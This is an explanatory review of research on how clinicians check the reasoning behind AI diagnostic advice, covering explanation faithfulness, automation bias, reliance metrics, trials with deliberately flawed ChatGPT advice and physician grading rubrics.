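# How clinicians judge the reasoning behind AI advice, and whether explanations help them or only persuade them

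## The task of checking an AI system's clinical reasoning

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, for instance by suggesting a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment. Early programs, in the 1970s, followed written rules that a doctor could trace line by line. Current systems have learned statistical patterns from large datasets, and nobody can trace their reasoning in the same way. The clinician still makes the final decision and is responsible for it, so hospitals and regulators expect the clinician to check the advice first. Many developers therefore include an explanation of why the system gave its answer. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong or only make all advice more convincing.

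An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a label, usually with a probability. The usual explanation is a heat map (or saliency map), a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the output. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned from text and answers in writing. A clinician can give it a patient's history and ask for a diagnosis or a plan. An LLM can justify its answer in a few sentences, cite guidelines or papers, or give a step-by-step explanation, which is written reasoning that leads to the answer (called chain-of-thought in the technical literature). Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they come after the answer, often from a separate method or model. Most heat maps are post-hoc, as is the paragraph an LLM writes when a doctor asks why it gave an answer.

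### What the check consists of

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with fever, cough and breathlessness. A classifier labels her chest X-ray "pneumonia", and its heat map colours the base of the right lung. An LLM given her notes produces the same diagnosis. It lists her temperature of 38.4 °C, her raised white cell count and the shadow at the right lung base, and advises amoxicillin.

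The doctor first checks the stated facts against the record: whether the temperature was 38.4, whether the white cell count comes from this morning or from an admission last year, and whether there is a shadow on the film at all. Each check takes only a moment, but a more thorough explanation can take longer to check because it contains more statements. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 clinical studies, describes this as hidden work, because the usual measures of time saved leave out most of the work clinicians do to verify outputs, settle disagreements with the system, deal with false alarms and document their reasons.

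The next part of the check requires medical knowledge. A raised white cell count fits pneumonia, but it also occurs in patients who take steroids, and a doctor who does not remember this will accept the count as good evidence of pneumonia. Clinicians working outside their own field have the most to gain from advice, but they are also the least equipped for this part of the check.

It is even harder to notice what the explanation leaves out. Suppose the patient had a knee replacement two weeks ago, and an old discharge letter records a penicillin allergy. The surgery makes a blood clot in the lung a serious possibility, and such a clot can cause fever, breathlessness and a shadow on the X-ray. The allergy rules out amoxicillin. Every sentence the LLM wrote may be true, yet none of them leads the doctor to either fact. To find them she has to go through the whole record, which is the work the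 advice was meant to save her. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the name "AI omission trust" for a related habit, treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. In their thought experiment, a radiology department uses a system that detects 95% of lung nodules, and its radiologists must write down their own assessment before they see anything the system has flagged. When the system flags nothing, the rule does not apply, and a nodule among the missed 5% gets less scrutiny than it would have had without the AI. The hypothesis is plausible but so far has no data of its own.

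The doctor must next weigh the alternatives, pneumonia, a clot or heart failure, and the advice has already influenced that comparison. According to a brief on AI in healthcare from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people who have one plausible answer in front of them find it harder to think of less common ones. They also scrutinise an output less when it matches what they already suspected. Finally, the doctor has to decide, usually with other patients waiting. AHRQ expects automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, when time is short and workload is heavy. A system that is nearly always right also makes errors easier to miss, because people who rarely see one stop watching for them.

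Clinicians may not do all this checking in practice. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they used an LLM to work through difficult written cases. This was a vignette study, in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of treating patients. The clinicians gave the model plenty of detail, then scanned its reply, picked out a single cue that confirmed their view, and moved on. They engaged more closely when the researchers had them first write a referral note to a specialist and use it as the prompt, or when they saw the reasoning laid out as a diagram. A study of 12 people in online sessions cannot show how common this scanning is on a ward, but clinicians in a busy clinic are unlikely to read more slowly than these volunteers, who had 90 minutes set aside and no patient waiting.

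### Convincing, true and faithful

An explanation can be good or bad in three largely unrelated ways. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. Explanation correctness is whether its medical statements are true of the patient or image. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the AI's answer.

In the chest X-ray example, an explanation can be plausible without being correct or faithful. "There is a shadow at the base of the right lung, typical of pneumonia" is plausible to almost any doctor because pneumonia often looks like that, but it is correct only if the shadow is there. Even then, the explanation is unfaithful if the classifier's output depended on something else, such as a small marker in the corner of the film showing that it came from a portable machine. Staff bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so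 the marker may well have predicted pneumonia in the training data. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but is not medically relevant, is called a shortcut. A faithful heat map would highlight the marker and seem absurd to the doctor, even though the diagnosis might be right.

For a doctor, then, an unfaithful explanation can be harmless and a faithful one can be useless. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the reader verify the answer. They compare an unfaithful but checkable explanation to a person who reaches a solution by intuition and justifies it afterwards. Their argument applies to users, the clinicians who must decide whether one piece of advice is right for one patient. An unfaithful explanation is close to worthless to auditors,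 because they examine a system over many cases to find out what it relies on and where it will fail.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether a piece of AI advice is right. The most developed theory of when explanations help is based on it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice, as a choice people make by weighing costs and benefits. People can do the task alone, verify the advice, or accept it unchecked, which takes almost no effort. If verifying takes about as much effort as doing the task, an explanation gives them no reason to verify. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only where it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the case from scratch.

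The researchers tested the theory on mazes, in five studies with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference on small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had predicted a benefit for the medium ones. In other studies the effect was larger when the explanation was easier to follow; a highlighted path took less effort than one written out as "left, up, right". Paying people more for correct answers also made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

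Clinicians can take only limited lessons from this design because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall, so anyone who checked the explanation could recognise the error. Some medical tasks are like that. A hairline fracture is slow to find on a long series of films but quick to judge once the spot is marked, and a dose is easy to check when the system cites the right line of a trusted guideline. The case of the woman with the knee replacement is different, because the explanation directs her doctor to a shadow that the doctor would have looked at anyway, and telling pneumonia from a clot takes another test.

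Fok and Weld reached the same theory by reviewing other people's experiments. They tabulated 29 results on AI advice with explanations and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of the 29, which included mazes and trivia questions, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24, the team did better in only three, and in those three people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The 21 results with no gain included one on treating sepsis. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public when they did so.

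They also name two ways in which an explanation can mislead even an attentive reader. The AI may give a credible reason for a bad decision, so nothing in the explanation looks wrong. Or it may give a wrong explanation for a correct answer. The reader may then reject the answer, and a reader who doesn't still has to solve the case from scratch. Finding a flaw in the reasoning therefore does not settle the diagnosis, just as finding that a proposed path crosses a wall does not prove that a maze has no way out.

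Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply that this theory makes too much of verification. Their argument is mathematical. Let X be everything known about the patient, Ŷ the AI's answer and Z the explanation, and let R be the best average result that an ideally rational decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. A computer produces Z from X and Ŷ, so Z cannot contain anything about the patient that they do not, and

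R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal reader would gain nothing from an explanation, because explanations can only help people who fail to get everything out of the information they already have. Letting them verify the answer is one of several ways to help. For example, an explanation that suggests the system is unreliable for this kind of patient doesn't let the doctor verify the answer, but it may lead her to reconsider her own examination, which the AI never had.

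Their medical example is a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and not doing one scores ε, a value between 0 and 1. The best policy is to do a biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds ε, so an explanation has value only if it moves some doctor's estimate across that threshold in the right direction. Using a large set of hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε at 0.5, they calculated that perfect use of the patient data would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike. Four common types of explanation, taken on their own, conveyed much less than that, so a reader would still have had to get most of the benefit from the patient's own data. No clinicians took part, and a rule applied to written radiology reports stood in for their decisions.

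Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed an older experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's answer raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer, so some of the gain came from something else. People may have read more carefully, or they may have accepted more of the AI's answers.

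A later paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), accepts the link between verification and better decisions but adds that a check can be informative in principle and still too hard for a person to carry out. Dividing the check into small steps, like the five above, does not necessarily make it reliable. The paper describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The paper also cites fact-checking research in which LLM explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that were convincing.

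### Reliance and persuasion

To find out whether an explanation has helped, researchers need to measure how people respond to both right and wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this definition until the outcome is known. If a doctor is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person relies on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. That is a better rule for behaviour, but the simpler definition is enough for an experiment, because the researcher knows all the answers and counts over many cases.

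A further difficulty is that agreement proves little. When doctor and AI both say pneumonia from the start, the doctor may have relied on the AI or ignored it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases in which one of the two was right and the other wrong. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Two proportions follow:

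- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

An explanation that improves judgement raises relative AI reliance (RAIR), relative self-reliance (RSR), or both, without lowering either. An explanation that only persuades makes clinicians accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, so RAIR rises and RSR falls.

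Average accuracy hides the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the clinician alone is right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Without an explanation, the clinician accepts 70% of both correct and incorrect advice. In the 80 cases where the AI is right, the clinician accepts 56 correct answers and gets 60% of the other 24 right unaided, adding 14.4. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, the clinician rejects the advice in 6 and gets 3.6 of those right. The total is 74.0 correct answers.

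An explanation might instead raise acceptance to 85%, whether or not the advice is right. The clinician would then accept 68 correct answers, get another 7.2 right unaided, and correct only 1.8 of the AI's errors. The total would rise to 77.0, but the clinician would correct half as many AI errors as before. A different explanation might produce the same total by leaving acceptance of right advice at 70% and cutting acceptance of wrong advice to 45%.

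| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | 70.4 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Total correct | 74.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| RAIR | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| RSR | 30% | 15% | 55% |

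The persuasive explanation raises the total number of correct answers only because the AI is the better diagnostician. Each extra percentage point of blind acceptance replaces a judgement that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, which adds 0.2 correct cases. At 100% acceptance, the total is 80 and the clinician contributes nothing. A clinician who could perfectly tell right advice from wrong would reach 92. If the AI were worse than the clinician, for example on a group of patients missing from its training data, the same persuasion would lower the total. Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that, in general, blindly following a better AI raises expected accuracy without improving discernment, and that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy while pushing acceptance in opposite directions.

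The example is simpler than practice, where doctors and AI systems tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. Only 12 of the 100 cases count towards RSR, because the clinician must be right at first and the AI wrong. A small study of an accurate system would therefore have too few of these cases to measure RSR well.

Experiments outside medicine have found that explanations can persuade people whether or not the AI is right. In an online study by Bansal and colleagues, reanalysed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explanations improved decisions when the AI was correct and worsened them when it was not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on both photographs and technical specifications. Participants who could see that the two sources agreed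 followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Written explanations made decisions more accurate because participants accepted more of the advice overall, but participants became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### What clinical studies measure

Much of the clinical literature cannot detect this pattern because it measures how clinicians feel about the system. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used questionnaires or rating scales, 19 used interviews and similar material, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the advice, and 6 compared trust with whether the AI was right. Some studies used several methods, so these figures overlap, but at least 34 of the 57 neither observed what clinicians did with the advice nor compared trust with correctness.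 Twenty-eight of the 57 reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, which both helpful and merely persuasive explanations would produce.

People can even give higher ratings to AI support that helps them less. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they see the AI's advice or explanation, for example by having them wait. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A clinician who has little trust in a system may still follow its advice because many patients are waiting.

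Accuracy is the other common measure. Strong and colleagues could identify a quantitative main outcome in 73 diagnostic studies, and in 39 of them it was accuracy. Their review also found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently. In 38 of these, researchers reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some styles of explanation increased mental load or led to over-reliance, so some studies must have found both. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies of explanations in healthcare and noted that most evaluations in the field concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Performance here includes accuracy, which is ambiguous in the way the worked example shows.

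Most studies that measure appropriate reliance are outside medicine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the research on human-AI decisions since 2018 and found 22 experiments that measured this reliance from people's actual choices. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Twenty recruited lay people or crowdworkers, and the most common tasks came from education, business and leisure. Figures for practising clinicians are rare, but one set comes from dermatologists who judged AI answers with cited sources.

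## Trained physicians given flawed ChatGPT advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues measured over-reliance on AI by planting errors in its advice and seeing how often physicians followed them. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with physicians who had already taken a course on what LLMs can do and how to judge their output. *NEJM AI* published it as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

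The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the trial they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could consult the unmodified recommendations. The other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

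The planted errors were false diagnostic information. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. It also calls them hallucinations, the common term for false statements in an LLM's output.

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) set out the scoring in advance. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so most of the score came from the reasoning around it. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

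| | Unmodified advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% (SD 19.7) | 73.3% (SD 30.5) | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% (SD 28.9) | 76.1% (SD 42.5) | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because the group with planted errors also had three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three for both reasoning and top diagnosis, 23 points below the other group for reasoning and 29 points below it for top diagnosis. The drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice, since about 30% never consulted ChatGPT.

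The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from trials that lack the necessary comparison group as signals for further research. A sister trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, offers a rough comparison. In it, 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan worked through similar tasks, and those without an LLM scored 42.6%. If the two trials' cases were equally hard, physicians did better with flawed advice than with none, and the planted errors removed part of a large benefit. But the sister trial's cases may have been harder, since physicians who used the LLM scored 71.4% there, compared with 84.9% for those given unmodified advice in the later trial.

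The study also cannot show how much the reasons in the advice mattered, because nobody received a diagnosis without them. The physicians could see the advice before they committed to an answer, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) cannot be calculated. The error rate was also artificial. An LLM that is wrong in one case out of 50 would lower average performance less, but its errors would be easier to miss.

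### Why training did not protect them

The physicians' performance dropped a lot even though all of them had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. We can't tell from the scores where the physicians' checks failed, but each step of checking requires something that a course on LLMs can hardly provide.

Physicians can check the facts in ChatGPT's advice against the case description. Training should help most with this check, because it teaches people to expect invented facts. An invented test result is also easy to spot when the case fits on a page or two. Physicians can still miss a subtle diagnostic error this way if every stated fact is true and only the conclusion is wrong.

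A physician needs to know the disease to judge whether the facts support the conclusion, and twenty hours of training on prompts and evaluation do not teach which findings separate one cause of chest pain from another. Training is also little help when the advice leaves out the right diagnosis, because a physician who has learned to be suspicious of an LLM's statements has no statement about that diagnosis to question. A course also cannot easily undo the influence of a recommendation that already names a likely diagnosis.

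The physician then has to make the final decision within about 12 minutes. A general warning that LLMs make mistakes applies equally to all six recommendations, so it doesn't help the physician identify which three to distrust. Anyone who took the warning fully seriously would have to work out every case independently. Checking the advice would then take as much effort as solving the case, and Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to accept advice unchecked in that situation.

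*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial by the same team, supports this account. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colours showed them which cases needed a closer look, which the course could not do. However, planted errors are a favourable test for this method because the researchers put them only into ChatGPT's advice, whereas several LLMs may share a natural error and all rate it as accurate.

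Two other studies tested medical students after training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), 185 second-year students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students with the weakest first answers gained most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged group did, so they apparently recognized its influence but not whether it had helped them. According to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, medical students in a study by Waldock and colleagues identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after specific training.

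### Wrong advice with and without reasons

Clinicians also follow wrong advice that comes without any written argument. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists as they read mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its suggestions were correct for all ten practice mammograms and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

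In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested several remedies, including showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. The trial in Pakistan makes it doubtful that general teaching is enough.

Experience seems to protect radiologists from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Because the study had only nine readers, the difference between experience levels is only suggestive.

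An AI can also mislead radiologists by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This change in gaze is better evidence of automation bias than the drop in sensitivity alone, because it indicates that the radiologists searched less thoroughly.

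To measure the effect of explanations, researchers have to vary the explanations themselves. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw no explanation, another saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw misleading ones. The misleading explanations matched the correct ones in length and format, and many combined true premises with a false conclusion.

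Solan (2026), in a news report on the trial, puts accuracy at 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. The option that the misleading explanation promoted made up 70% of the wrong answers in the misleading group, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Its share of all answers therefore rose from about 20% without explanations to about 64% with misleading ones. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 3, averaged 1.42 without an explanation and about 1.9 with either kind. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases.

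The finding that misleading explanations did harm is easier to believe than the finding that correct ones did not help. An accuracy of 21% is close to guessing if a question has four or five options, so these students knew too little to check much of what they read. But a student who followed the correct explanations should have scored far above 23%. Either the students followed the misleading explanations but resisted the correct ones, which would be odd, or the correct explanations made the answer less clear than the misleading ones did. Each explanation was also either entirely correct or designed to mislead, whereas real AI explanations are often partly right.

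In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare the trial, published in the same journal, with a more hopeful study by Xin and colleagues. That study followed 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision during 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with AI had higher AI literacy later, which was associated with higher critical-thinking scores. Ong, Sui and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the difference between the two studies' results. A simpler possibility is that the studies measured different things. Xin and colleagues relied on self-reports, and students can feel they are thinking more critically without catching more errors.

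### Good advice left unused

Physicians can also fail to benefit from an LLM that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US physicians at the end of 2023, about a year and a half before the trial with planted errors. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients, and their answers were scored with a scheme much like the one described above. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

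Goh and colleagues also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, and its median score was 92%. Physicians would have scored far higher if they had copied those answers instead of adding their own judgement. But they may not have seen answers that good, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs in advance. The researchers think this may explain the gap, and they propose training in how to write prompts. Physicians may also have seen good answers and not adopted them.

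The sister trial in Pakistan partly fits the proposal. Its trained physicians gained 27.5 percentage points from using the LLM, after adjustment, but they had much more room to improve because their baseline was 42.6%, compared with 74% in the US trial. All of them had taken the training, so the gain can't be attributed to it. The LLM alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

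*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials that also found benefits. In one from 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better management decisions but took longer. In the other, from 2026, an LLM improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. These benefits make the 2024 result a poor guide to whether LLMs help physicians today. But the gap between what an LLM can do and what physicians get from it has persisted, as physicians with the LLM did not clearly outperform the LLM alone in either trial.

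Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, more directly measured reluctance to use advice. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to judge 24 pictures of skin lesions. For each picture, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then move the slider. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 pictures, and the researchers told participants at the start that it was about 80% accurate.

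The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9% over 5,352 judgements, while adopting every AI answer would have given 79%. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of these, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists kept the right answer in 487 of these, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%.

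The high RSR mostly reflects a general reluctance to change answers rather than good judgement. Dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and a wrong answer in only 10%. Some of this comes from the scoring, which counted any slider position near the middle as wrong, so a small loss of certainty could turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a finer measure of how far they moved towards the advice, dermatologists followed correct advice slightly more than incorrect advice. Those who trusted the system more had higher RAIR and lower RSR, which is the pattern mere persuasion would produce.

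### Lower trust without rejection

In a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded trust and behaviour for the same pieces of advice. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant judged 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM, which were correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it, and then learned whether it was correct.

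Participants rated wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than correct ones, after adjustment for factors such as case difficulty. Yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, or about 16%, including 26 that they didn't answer within the 45-second limit. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

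The gap between trust and behaviour may arise partly because participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale but could only accept or reject the advice. A person whose trust drops by less than one point will often still be willing to accept it. The average may also combine people who recognised an error and rejected the advice with others who noticed nothing. Choudhury and colleagues caution that their data do not show that anyone recognised an error and accepted the advice anyway.

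Nurses who do not usually make diagnoses may find such errors harder to spot than physicians would, and the panel company did not give the researchers independent proof of anyone's profession. However, participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, an advantage clinicians seldom have. They still accepted half of its wrong recommendations, even though more than half of all its recommendations were wrong.

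## Physicians grading AI reasoning with rubrics

Researchers who test LLMs often ask physicians to grade the answers. This is easier than using AI in a clinic because the physicians have no patient to treat, usually have enough time, and are given a rubric that lists what to look for and describes what earns each score. Their grades show how well people can judge AI reasoning when they have nothing else to do.

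### Scoring an answer

Medical educators wrote the first clinical-reasoning rubrics to grade notes by doctors in training. One of them, R-IDEA, gives up to ten points in total for a summary of the patient's problem, a list of possible diagnoses, and explanations of the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. The scales are coarse. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians at two US medical schools graded about 1,400 admission notes with R-IDEA and could give only 0, 1 or 2 for the list of diagnoses.

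*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers a more detailed guide for grading LLM answers, with seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Graders give scores from 1 to 5, and most scales describe in words what each score means. Before grading begins, clinicians write a key for the case that lists what a good answer must contain, which alternatives are acceptable and which errors are critical to safety. Graders must judge the answer only against information the LLM had at the time, not against a diagnosis that a later test revealed.

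Take the invented woman with fever and breathlessness again, and suppose the LLM had her whole record, including the recent knee replacement and the penicillin allergy. It writes: "This 68-year-old woman has fever (38.4 °C), cough and breathlessness. She has a raised white cell count and a shadow at the right lung base. These findings indicate pneumonia. Start amoxicillin." The key names a clot in the lung as a diagnosis to consider, a test for it as essential, and the allergy as a reason to avoid amoxicillin. A grader might score the answer like this:

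| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4 | The findings lead clearly to the conclusion |
| Efficiency | 4 | Nothing irrelevant or repeated |
| Problem representation | 2 | Leaves out the recent surgery |
| Completeness | 1 | Leaves out both the clot and the allergy |
| Possible diagnoses | 1 | Misses a dangerous alternative |
| Choice of tests | 1 | No test for a clot |
| Expressed uncertainty | 1 | Treats pneumonia as certain |
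| Harm avoidance | 1 | Recommends a drug the patient must not have |
| Safety-critical error | Yes | High scores elsewhere cannot cancel it |

The two good scores are for qualities a reader can judge from the answer alone. Most of the low scores require the grader to know something the answer leaves out, which the key supplies.

Factual accuracy is harder to score. Every statement about the patient is true, which suggests a 4. But the rubric's description of a 1 lists contraindicated treatment as an example of a harmful factual error, so another physician could reasonably choose 1. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested how often physicians using their rubric disagree this widely, but other researchers have measured agreement on their own rubrics.

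### How far physicians agree

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, pairs health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for judging an LLM's replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked a criterion as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Dermatologists grading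 the quality of explanations for skin diagnoses agreed about as weakly, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. HealthBench's developers reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%.

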